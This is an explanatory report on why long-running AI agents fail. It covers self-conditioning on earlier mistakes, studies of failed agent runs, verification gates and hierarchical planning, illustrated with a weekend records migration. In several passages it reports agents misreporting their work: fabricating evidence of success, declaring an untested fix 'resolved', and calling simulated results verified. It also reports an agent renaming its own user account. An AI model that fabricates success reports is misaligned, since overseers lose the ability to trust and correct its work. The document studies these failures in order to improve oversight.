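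The researchers tested open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the sequences. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had more trouble when they also had to keep track of the total.

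Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sequences went on. The researchers counted a turn as accurate if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

The two likely causes were that the growing text was harder to process and that the models were influenced by the mistakes in it. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the record, the smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The models' accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and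 a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

Larger models avoided only the first problem. When the record of earlier turns contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate on turn 100, as expected if the chance of an error is the same on every turn. But they too became less accurate when the record contained errors.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers found that these models didn't refer back to earlier answers in their reasoning. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Models that were only told to think step by step still showed self-conditioning.

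Two other remedies were less broadly useful. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped with the running sum, where the only earlier result it needed was the last total, but the records agent may need a decision it made 150 steps ago. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks took up context space and sometimes contained arithmetic errors.

In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could do 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could do no more than six. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

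The researchers acknowledge that real tasks have more possible actions and more ways to fail. To see whether self-conditioning also occurs there, they read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They estimated that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own history or may simply lack the ability to do that step.

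### Success by task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested agents on tasks closer to office work. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task in each of two harnesses. This produced 23,392 runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rates were:

| Estimated human time | Average success | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B | Mistral Nemo |
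|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% | 53.5% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% | 12.1% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% | 12.1% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% | 8.1% |

Success fell as tasks got longer, but it didn't fall any further for the longest tasks. The drop also depended on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing only fell from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length, so agents doing document work had fewer chances to make a mistake.

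Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B's success rate on short tasks was 75.8%, so with independent errors it would complete 0.758⁴ = 33% of the longer tasks, but it completed 22%. They conclude that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong.

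Their table doesn't support this as a general result. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than independence predicts at that length. DeepSeek V3 was predicted to succeed on 74% of tasks and succeeded on 85%. Besides Qwen3 30B, only GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted, by about two percentage points, well within its margin of error. For tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which the researchers treat as two short tasks, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. The result also depends on the multiplier. If a long task counted as six short ones, the minimum suggested by the human times, independence would predict a 19% success rate for Qwen3 30B, and the model would have done better than predicted.

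Khanal and colleagues also make a mistake in their mathematical argument when they claim that, at a given error rate, positive correlation between errors makes an error-free run less likely. If the error rate is e, the chance that two steps both succeed is (1 − e)² plus the covariance of their errors, so positive correlation raises that chance. For example, if each step fails 1% of the time and they always fail together, both succeed 99% of the time, compared with about 98% if they fail independently.

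The researchers also point to early failures, which are more common on long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. This may be because a confused agent stays confused, but the first part of a long task may also be harder. The harness also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same tool call, so some agents may have lost the chance to recover.

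Agents may well persist in their errors, and the running-sum experiments show one way this can happen. But success rates at different task lengths can't establish that they do, for the same reason that they can't establish whether the hazard rises or falls during a run.

### What catching errors early is worth

Under the independence model, most of the benefit of checking comes from finding an error soon after it happens, wherever in the run that is. Suppose the manager checks the migration only at the end and starts again if anything is wrong. With a 13% chance of success each time, she needs more than seven attempts on average, or about 149 hours of agent work, but she has only 63 hours. If she instead has a perfect check after every 50 steps, and the agent goes back to the last correct state when a check finds an error, the average falls to about 33 hours. That figure excludes the time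 the checks take, and real checks miss some errors.

If the hazard changes during a run, the checks are worth more in some places than in others. The table compares three agents that all have a 13% chance of completing the 200 steps:

| Hazard | Chance of completing the first 50 steps | Chance of completing the last 50, after 150 without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 42% | 73% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 61% | 61% |
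| Rising (k = 2) | 88% | 42% |

If the hazard falls during the run, the manager should watch the start closely and can relax later. But if it rises, the agent is most likely to fail in the last steps on Saturday, and a good start on Friday evening is weak evidence about them.

Early checks are also informative when a mixture contains easy and hard tasks, because an early failure suggests that the task is hard. In the invented benchmark, a failure in the first hour raises the chance that the task is hard from 50% to 83%. If the agent starts again, its chance of getting through that hour is 57%, down from 70% the first time. Further failures make it still more likely that the agent can't do the task reliably, and at some point it is better to give the task to a person than to try again.

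If errors lead to more errors, catching one early also prevents later ones. Because of self-conditioning, adding a corrected total to a long list of wrong ones may not be enough, so the harness should probably remove the mistake from what the model reads. The extra benefit of preventing later errors may be small for models that reason before answering, because wrong answers in the history didn't affect the Qwen3 reasoning models.

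The accounts also lead to opposite advice about splitting up a task. An undated forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that dividing a plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because the hazard falls as an agent works and each new agent starts at the high initial failure rate. Zhao's proof removes the basis for this argument, because METR's data don't show that the hazard falls within a task. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks and restarting the agent for each piece. They estimate that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success on the longest tasks from 34% towards the 76% it achieves on short ones.

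That estimate doesn't account for the need for every piece to succeed. Four pieces at 76% each give 33%, so splitting alone gains nothing. If a reliable check found each failed piece and the agent retried it once, the figure would rise to 79%, provided the second try was independent of the first. On a piece the agent always gets wrong, the second try would fail too.

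## Where errors enter a run and why they persist

Success rates show how often runs fail, but not which steps a manager should check. To find those steps, researchers have to read the trajectories of failed runs and trace each failure back to where it began.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who design dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. As Wang and colleagues define these terms for agents, a fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure is a violation of the task's requirements.

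Suppose the records agent decides, without checking, that the old system writes the day before the month. That decision is the fault. The errors are the wrong assumption in the agent's notes and, later, the wrong birth dates in the new database. The failure occurs on Monday, when the manager receives a system with wrong dates. If the agent notices and corrects all the errors on Saturday, there is no failure. A run can also fail even if its result is correct, for instance if the agent shows customer data to someone not authorized to see it.

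The distinction matters for repairs because errors can remain after the fault is fixed. Even if the agent reads every later date correctly, the dates it has already loaded are still wrong.

### The renamed account

The run in which an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model renamed itself "Alex Turner" shows how one fault can lead to several errors. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated company to test agents on 175 tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the colleagues whom agents could message through the company chat. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks.

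Wang and colleagues reconstructed the run from its released log. The agent opened the page for managing user accounts with its second browser action. Seven actions later, its own account had the name and username of Alex Turner, and the directory listed two people with that name. The agent then guessed one address each for the repository and the company wiki and tried two web searches, all without success. Finally, it opened a private chat with a colleague called Mike Chen, wrote "Hi Alex" followed by its question, and began its 81 turns of waiting.

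The agent first erred by changing the directory instead of searching it, which left a false entry there. It made a second error when it wrote to Chen and concluded that it had asked Turner. The agent had received evidence of both errors, since the directory showed the duplicate name and the chat showed Chen's name, but it never checked either.

No single remedy would have fixed all of this. The harness could have caught the misdirected question by comparing the message's recipient with the person named in the task. A rule that alerts a person after several identical replies would have ended the wait. But neither would have corrected the wrong name on the account, and neither would returning the agent to an earlier saved state, because the account belongs to the chat system.

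### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues then examined 95 other failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. Of those 88, 29 were runs of Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 59 were runs of CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a team of experts. The remaining seven runs came from MAD, a collection that includes long programming logs.

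A separate instance of Claude annotated each trajectory by reading it from start to finish and filling in a form with 38 fields. It identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, then recorded how the error spread, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and how the agents responded. It had to cite particular steps for its findings so that readers could check them. The researchers revised the form after a trial on 20 runs showed 14 points where it didn't fit what happened.

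In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from the fault to the final wrong output, or to the end of the run, was 67% of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions that an agent made despite having adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. In 71 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' own picture of the task, such as a plan or a list of facts.

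In 68 runs, or 72%, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they had it available but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or a retry. None of these responses removed the faulty state completely, and only four removed part of it.

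That last result is less bad than it sounds, because the method almost guarantees it. All the runs had failed, and Claude was looking for faults whose consequences reached the failure, which excluded any fault that agents had fully repaired. The study therefore shows what incomplete responses look like, but not how often agents fully repair their errors.

A comparison with human labels shows that agents did repair some errors in these runs. For each Who&When run, a person had marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude's starting point was within one step of the marked step in 52 of the 88 runs. It was earlier than the marked step in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. It was later in 11 runs, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked error and then failed for another reason.

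This comparison is the only check of Claude's annotations against human judgement. No human annotator filled in the same form for the same runs, so it is unknown how far people would agree with Claude. Wang and colleagues expect that a human check would change some of the fault-type labels.

Some of the failures weren't entirely the agents' doing. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, so the agents had no chance to correct earlier errors. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of them. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

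Claude also judged which controls would have detected each error and been able to act on it, though nobody reran the agents with the controls in place to test these judgments. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have met both conditions in 74% of runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

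The runs also took place in test environments, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. Restoring the agent's state would probably be enough even less often in work like the records migration, where the agent sends emails and changes live accounts.

### The same early start in coding agents

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, offer stronger evidence about timing, because people decided the final labels. They studied 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, both reviewers worked from Claude's draft, which may have increased their agreement.

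The researchers marked three moments in each failed run. These runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The decisive error, which determined the eventual failure, came at a median of step 7. The run locked in at a median of step 12, after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

In half of the runs, the decisive error and lock-in were at most one step apart, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues identified lock-in in hindsight, by the absence of any later recovery. They didn't test whether outside help could still have saved a run.

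In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository.

How early a fault seems to occur depends partly on how long the agent continues after it. In the Alex Turner run, the agent finished renaming its account about 9% of the way through its 98 actions. If it had stopped the first time it said it was waiting, the renaming would have come halfway through. The step numbers from the coding runs don't have this problem. But they don't show that the risk of a decisive error falls as a run goes on, since an agent with a constant 10% risk on each step would also make half of these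 errors by step 7.

### Planning errors under different names

In a third study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of work, collecting more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer by adding subtasks, and success dropped sharply beyond a length that differed between domains. A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories.

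The researchers report that planning errors, especially bad subplans, account for a substantial share of failures, along with forgotten instructions and limited memory. They also say planning errors often arise early and spread to later actions. This agrees with the other two studies, but the researchers give no timings in their main text to support it.

The three studies differ in what they counted:

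| | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang, Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 95 failed | 1,184 failed, 610 successful | More than 3,100 |
| Work | Mostly research questions, done by teams of agents | Command-line tasks | Websites, operating systems, databases, simulated robots |
| Who labelled the failures | Claude | Two people, from Claude's drafts | A language model, compared with a person on 40 runs |
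| Main categories | Wrong decision 42%, fabrication 26%, misread or dropped observation 11% | Misused information 58%, lack of knowledge or skill 33%, environment 9% | Problems arising during the run 72.5%, limits of the agent's design 27.5% |

The studies classify planning errors differently. In the 95 runs, 24 faults entered while an agent was deliberating or dividing up the task, and 34 while agents were carrying out their actions. Zhao and colleagues have no planning category. Their most common cause, at 31% of decisive errors, is a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't verified. Agents then based their later plans on that assumption. The studies show that an early wrong belief or plan can spoil everything after it, but their results can't be combined to estimate what share of failures comes from planning.

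The three studies would classify the records agent's unchecked assumption about dates differently. Zhao and colleagues would call it a false premise, which they count as misused information. Wang, Bai and colleagues would call it a false assumption, which they count among the limits of the agent's design. Wang and colleagues would probably call it a wrong decision, but they would call it a fabrication if the agent claimed to have checked the format, and a misreading if the agent had seen the format and got it wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues also treat the accumulation of earlier mistakes as a kind of failure, whereas the other two studies record how an error spreads separately from its cause.

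The third study's labels are also less certain. Two experts who labelled the same 40 runs reached a kappa of only 0.61. The language model's labels closely matched one person's (kappa 0.84), but another expert might have labelled many of the failures differently.

### Detecting, responding and removing

Zhao and colleagues included successful runs, so they could examine what agents do differently when they recover. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so avoiding errors was not the main difference. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Timing probably explains part of this gap, because in many failed runs the first sign appeared only after lock-in, when the agent could no longer recover.

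**Detecting** an error is much easier for someone who knows how the run ended. Claude had that information when it found contradicting evidence in 72% of the 95 runs. Zhao and colleagues gave another model only the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. Even when given the task's requirements, the model recognised only 29% of the runs that had locked in. Errors that look plausible are especially hard to detect. In an experiment by Obada Kraishan, cited by Wang and colleagues, agents flagged 91% of faults that produced an explicit error message but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value.

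**Responding** means acting on a detected problem, and the response may miss the cause. Magentic-One's orchestrator often noticed that its agents were going in circles and ordered a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. In 24% of the failed coding runs, the agent detected after lock-in that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps.

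Successful recoveries in the coding runs took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting repair attempts. A limit seems sensible as a prompt to reconsider the diagnosis, but a strict one could cut off repairs that take longer because the problem is harder.

**Removing** an error means correcting the faulty state and everything the agent has derived from it. Suppose the old customer system actually writes the month first. The records agent reads 04/13/1980 as the fourth day of month 13, and the new database rejects the record. If the agent only swaps the two numbers in the rejected records, it has detected and responded to an error. But it still reads 04/03/1980 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and the database accepts that date. To remove the error, the agent has to correct the assumption in its notes and conversion script,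 then convert every date again.

This gets harder as the error spreads. In 85 of the 95 runs, the faulty state crossed from one part of the system into another, for example from an agent's notes into a message and then into another agent's action. An agent can also overlook another agent's warning. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which HyperAgent, a multi-agent programming system, tried to fix a slider that blocked the other controls in a plotting library. The agent that tested the fix opened an interactive window but never operated the slider. It reported that the issue "has been resolved", then added, "The above output is just an example." The planner thanked it for the test results, declared the solution tested and ended the task.

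A manager who read only the planner's conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it. In the coding study, agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. Claims of success made late in a run therefore need to be checked against the work itself.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate the value of removing errors. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and while an error remains, each step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. If the agent never removes errors, it has about a 10% chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of removing an existing error at each step, its chance of success rises to about 60%. A monitor that only flags errors would leave that chance at about 10% unless somebody removed them.

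## What hierarchical planning is and what it can save

An agent can fix an error with less work if it knows which part of the task to redo. Hierarchical planning divides the task into parts. The upper level of the plan lists subgoals, and the lower levels break each subgoal into actions. In the records migration, merging duplicate customers is a subgoal, and running a database query is an action. A single model can work at all levels, or a planner can set the subgoals and workers can carry them out.

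Hierarchical planning is much older than language models. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) described ABSTRIPS, a program that planned at successively finer levels of detail. As *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) explains, the planner first solves a simpler version of the problem that leaves out some conditions, then inserts the actions needed to meet them. For a robot that has to carry boxes between rooms, the simpler version can leave out the doors, because the robot can open them on the way. If the robot's task is to close a certain door, the simpler version has to include that door.

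A to-do list has only the upper level of a hierarchical plan, because it doesn't connect its items to actions. It also often leaves out what would count as finishing an item. An agent that works step by step, with only the lower level, chooses each action from what it has just observed, so there may be no intermediate result for anyone to check. A hierarchical planner works out the steps for the case at hand, whereas a fixed workflow runs steps a developer chose beforehand, varying only at branches the developer wrote.

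Many systems mix these approaches, for example by planning the subgoals in advance and choosing actions one at a time within each subgoal. Chen and colleagues suggest that planning ahead works best when the environment is predictable, and that agents should commit to less as uncertainty grows. They add that nobody has yet tested this cleanly.

### Tasks, methods and refinement

The most explicit form of hierarchical planning is the hierarchical task network (HTN). Most planners start from a description of the state they have to reach, but an HTN planner starts from a set of tasks to perform. As *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) describes, the planner can carry out primitive tasks directly but has to break compound tasks into smaller ones. To do so, it picks an applicable method, which is a recipe for breaking down a task, and replaces the task with the method's subtasks.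 It repeats this step, called a refinement, until only primitive tasks remain.

The records migration could have these ten subgoals at its upper level. For simplicity, assume that each takes 20 of the 200 steps.

| | Subgoal | When to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the old records | The export contains as many records as the old system |
| 2 | Match old fields to new ones | Every old field has a destination or a reason for leaving it out |
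| 3 | Convert dates and other formats | A sample agrees with customers' original documents |
| 4 | Merge duplicates | No customer appears twice and none has disappeared |
| 5 | Load a trial batch | The new system accepts and displays every record |
| 6 | Load the remaining records | The totals agree with the merged export |
| 7 | Test orders and invoices | Test orders produce correct invoices |
| 8 | Switch the website over | New orders arrive in the new system |
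| 9 | Switch billing over | Each new order leads to one invoice |
| 10 | Ask customers to set a new password | Each customer gets one email with a working link |

The fourth subgoal might have two methods. The first applies if every record has a reliable customer number, and merges records with the same number. The second applies if numbers are missing, and compares names, birth dates and addresses, merges the exact matches and sets doubtful pairs aside for a person to review. Merging a pair is still a compound task, which the planner refines into moving the orders to one record, redirecting the invoices and dropping the other record from the export.

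Several HTN planners use the first method whose conditions hold, according to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014). The order of the methods can change the plan. If the method that compares names were listed first and had no conditions, the planner would use it even when reliable customer numbers were available.

People write what they know about the work into the methods, which *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) compares to standard operating procedures. If nobody has written methods for a job, a language model can generate a decomposition, but nobody will have checked it.

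Planners also differ in whether they can mix the steps of different tasks. *SHOP2* (2011) describes two planners that plan tasks in the order they will be performed. The older, SHOP, must finish one task before starting the next, while SHOP2 can interleave their steps. An agent that interleaves could match fields while the export is still running. This saves time, but the agent has then already built on the export before anyone can accept it.

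### The search argument

The classical argument for hierarchical planning is that it reduces the number of possibilities a planner has to consider. If there are b options at each step and the plan has d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. Now suppose that the planner knows k evenly spaced subgoals and can reach each one independently. It then needs k separate searches of d/k steps each, so the number of possibilities falls to about

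k × b^(d/k).

With three options at each step and 20 steps, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. Five subgoals can split this into five searches of four steps each. Each search covers 3^4 = 81 sequences, for a total of 405. The total is much smaller because the counts for each search are added rather than multiplied.

The saving also grows with the length of the plan. If the plan doubles to 40 steps and the planner has ten subgoals, the total number of sequences to search doubles to 810, while a direct search would have to cover about 12 billion billion. Knoblock describes this as a reduction from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, which holds only under certain assumptions.

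The 405 sequences don't include the work of finding good subgoals. But even if the planner tried a thousand sets of subgoals and considered 405 sequences for each, a direct search would still consider about 8,600 times as many sequences.

A language model proposes a few actions that seem likely to work instead of going through every possible sequence, so these figures don't predict how much time or money an agent would save. The argument applies most directly when the agent has to try alternatives, such as when it can't tell which of several conversion rules is causing an error.

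### Subgoals that interfere

The calculation assumes that reaching one subgoal doesn't undo another. Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) presents a small puzzle by the computer scientist Gerald Sussman that shows how easily this assumption fails. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. An agent that can move one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

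The two obvious subgoals are to put A on B and to put B on C. If the agent tries to put A on B first, it moves C to the table and places A on B, but then it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it puts B on C first, A ends up under both other blocks. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The agent has to start on the first subgoal, complete the second, and then return to the first.

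Similarly, suppose the migration agent has checked that every invoice belongs to an existing customer, then merges two customer records and drops one of the customer numbers. The invoices under that number no longer belong to an existing customer. The merge has undone an earlier result, although each subgoal looked fine when the agent finished it.

Some problems require an agent to undo finished work. Korf (1985) pointed out that all known algorithms for the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube break subgoals they have already reached. A supervisor who accepts an intermediate result may therefore need to check it again at the end.

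Interference also reduces the saving in search. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, point out that a planner has to solve interacting subproblems together. If two of the five four-step searches interact, they become one eight-step search with 6,561 possibilities, and the total rises from 405 to 6,804. If three interact, the total rises to about 530,000. If all five interact, it returns to 3.5 billion.

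### An upper plan that cannot work

Even if the subgoals don't interfere, there may be no permitted way to carry out the upper plan. The table above contains such a case, a reasonable-looking plan in which the agent switches the website over before billing.

Once the website has moved, new orders arrive in the new database, but billing still reads from the old one. The agent would have to copy each order to the old database. It has permission to read data there but not to write it, so no sequence of permitted actions gets the orders to billing.

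The opposite order works. If billing moves first, new orders still arrive in the old database, where the agent can read them and copy them into the new one. But the agent can't find this order by refining its current plan. It has to go back to the upper level and swap subgoals 8 and 9.

Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied hierarchies in which a planner never has to go back like this. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without returning to a higher level. The migration plan lacks this property. Bacchus and Yang describe it as a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet in practice. Knoblock's method for building hierarchies doesn't guarantee the property, because it ensures only that refining a plan leaves the upper level's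 results intact, not that a refinement exists.

When the property fails, planning with a hierarchy can be slower than planning without one. Bacchus and Yang saw this in experiments with ABSTRIPS and another planner, AbTweak, where abstraction helped only if most abstract plans could be refined. To explain the result, they modelled a hierarchy with n levels in which each plan has B possible refinements at the next level and the planner can refine any given plan with probability p.

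The search is easy when p is 1, because the planner never has to go back. It is also fairly easy when p is below 1/B, because bad plans fail quickly. It is hard in between, where many plans fail but only after the planner has worked out much of the detail. The search then grows by a factor of roughly (pB)^(n − 1). With ten possible refinements, half of which can be refined further, each extra level multiplies that factor by five, so adding levels to a plan can make the problem worse.

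In the same model, hierarchies usually do better if refinement becomes more likely to succeed at lower levels, because the planner then wastes less work on plans that fail late. This suggests that the agent should settle the doubtful points of the migration first. If it works out the details of the switch on Friday, it can change the plan with almost no extra work, rather than risk discovering a problem at that subgoal after the website has gone live.

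### Why splitting alone doesn't help reliability

A plan that is easier to find isn't necessarily easier to carry out without mistakes. At an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes a 20-step subgoal correctly with probability 0.99^20, or 81.8%. It completes all ten subgoals correctly with probability 0.818^10, or about 13%, the same as for 200 steps that aren't divided into subgoals.

The chance improves if the agent can find a failed subgoal and repeat it. Suppose there is a verification gate after each subgoal that catches 90% of failures and never rejects correct work. When the gate rejects a result, the agent restores the state from before the subgoal and tries again, as often as necessary. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

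| Outcome of one attempt | Probability |
|---|---|
| Correct, and the gate accepts it | 81.8% |
| Wrong, but the gate accepts it | 1.8% |
| Wrong, and the gate rejects it | 16.4% |

Only accepted results move on to the next subgoal, and 81.8 / (81.8 + 1.8), or 97.8%, of these are correct. If q is the chance that an attempt is correct and c the share of failures that the gate catches, this figure is

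q / (q + (1 − c)(1 − q)).

Over ten subgoals, the chance of success is 0.978^10, or about 80%. The repeats increase the average run from 200 steps to 239, so the migration takes about 24 hours instead of 20, not counting the time for the checks.

The improvement from 13% to 80% comes from the gates and the repeats. The subgoals help by keeping each repeat short. With one equally good gate at the end, the agent would have to redo the whole migration after every rejection. Its chance of success would be about 61%, and it would need 91 hours on average, more than the 63 available.

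In the remaining 20% of runs, the result passes all ten gates but is still wrong, and the manager would have no warning of this on Monday morning.

The 80% also depends on each repeat being a fresh chance. If the agent dropped a record by accident, it will probably not drop the same one again. But if it believes that the old system writes the day before the month, it will convert the dates wrongly every time. The next table keeps the chance that a first attempt fails at 18.2% and changes only the share of failures that every repeat reproduces:

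| Share of failures that every repeat reproduces | Chance that the run succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 75% | 22% |
| All | 13% |

The share may well be large, since in 59% of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, an agent restored to an earlier state would have repeated the fault. If the same held for subgoal failures in the migration, gates and repeats would raise the chance of success only to about 29%. The 29% figure is a rough illustration, because those runs involved other kinds of work.

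Repeating a subgoal can do harm if its plan is faulty. If the gate has a 10% chance of missing each failure, independently of earlier attempts, a wrong result has a 65% chance of getting through within ten tries. If the gate is a fixed test that always rejects that result, the agent will repeat the subgoal until it runs out of time. The agent therefore needs a limit on repeats, after which it reconsiders the plan.

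A gate can also depend on the same false belief as the work it checks. If the agent checks its dates against its own conversion rule, they will all pass. Comparing them with customers' original documents, as the third row of the plan requires, could reveal the mistake. The check has to come before any action the agent can't undo, such as sending the password email.

### What a supervisor can and can't see

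The manager can read ten subgoals in a few minutes, but 200 steps might take her most of Friday evening. She might notice that the plan has no backup, or that the website moves before billing. If she fixes the plan before the run, the agent doesn't spend time on one that can't work.

The subgoals also give her definite results to accept. She can judge whether the merged export contains every customer without following each query that produced it. If the result is wrong, the agent may need to redo only part of the work. For example, if it merged the wrong customers, it can keep the export, the field matches and the converted formats, and restart from the fourth subgoal. This is possible only if the harness saved the state after each subgoal, and it saves less work when the mistake came earlier. After an error in matching fields, the agent can keep little besides the export.

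But the upper plan doesn't show how the agent carries out each subgoal. Suppose some birth dates are missing, and the agent decides to treat records with the same name and address as one customer. A father and son who share both would become a single record. The plan would still have the same ten lines, and a check for duplicates would pass. To find the mistake, the manager would need to check that nobody had disappeared. Counting the records wouldn't be enough, because merging duplicates is supposed to reduce the number.

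In an HTN planner, the chosen method is part of the plan, so a supervisor can look it up. A language-model agent may make the same choice in the middle of a long script and never mention it in its summary. A manager who treated the agreed plan as a record of the work, as some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did, would miss that choice. The harness could require the agent to report how it intends to carry out certain subgoals before it starts them. The manager wouldn't need this for the export, which she can easily check afterwards, but she would want to know the rule for deciding that two customers are the same person.

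## How hierarchical agents perform in tests and in multi-day projects

A harness can give all ten subgoals of the records migration to a single agent that tracks its own progress, or give each subgoal to a separate worker. Researchers have compared both designs against agents that choose one action at a time, but only on short tasks and with models from 2025 or earlier. The results therefore can't show how well the newest agents would move customer records over a weekend.

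### Planner, workers and handoffs

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Decoupled Planning, a typical design with separate workers. In one example, a traveller wants a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900.

The planner first writes the subgoals and works out which depend on which. The agent has to choose the two cities before it can look for flights or rooms, but it can then look for those in either order. The planner then assigns every subgoal whose prerequisites are complete. Each worker receives a description of its subgoal and the results of the prerequisites, but not the full history of the run. It drafts a short plan and starts to act.

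After each action, the planner decides whether the subgoal is complete, has failed or needs more steps. If something unexpected happens, the worker revises only its own plan. After each batch of subgoals, the planner reviews the remaining ones and can rewrite, add or remove some. In the example, the worker looking for flights found no return flight from Peoria on the planned date and considered other transport, while the worker looking for rooms never saw the failed search.

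Giving each worker a separate context can limit the spread of errors because workers don't read each other's mistakes. This should also limit self-conditioning, the tendency of some models to make more errors after reading earlier ones. But a worker still receives the results of earlier subgoals, so a wrong result spreads as easily as a correct one.

Handoffs can also create errors that a single agent might avoid. For example, if the room worker isn't told that the other transport costs $300 more than the flight, it may choose a hotel the traveller can no longer afford. The planner can catch this only if it checks the combined cost against the budget.

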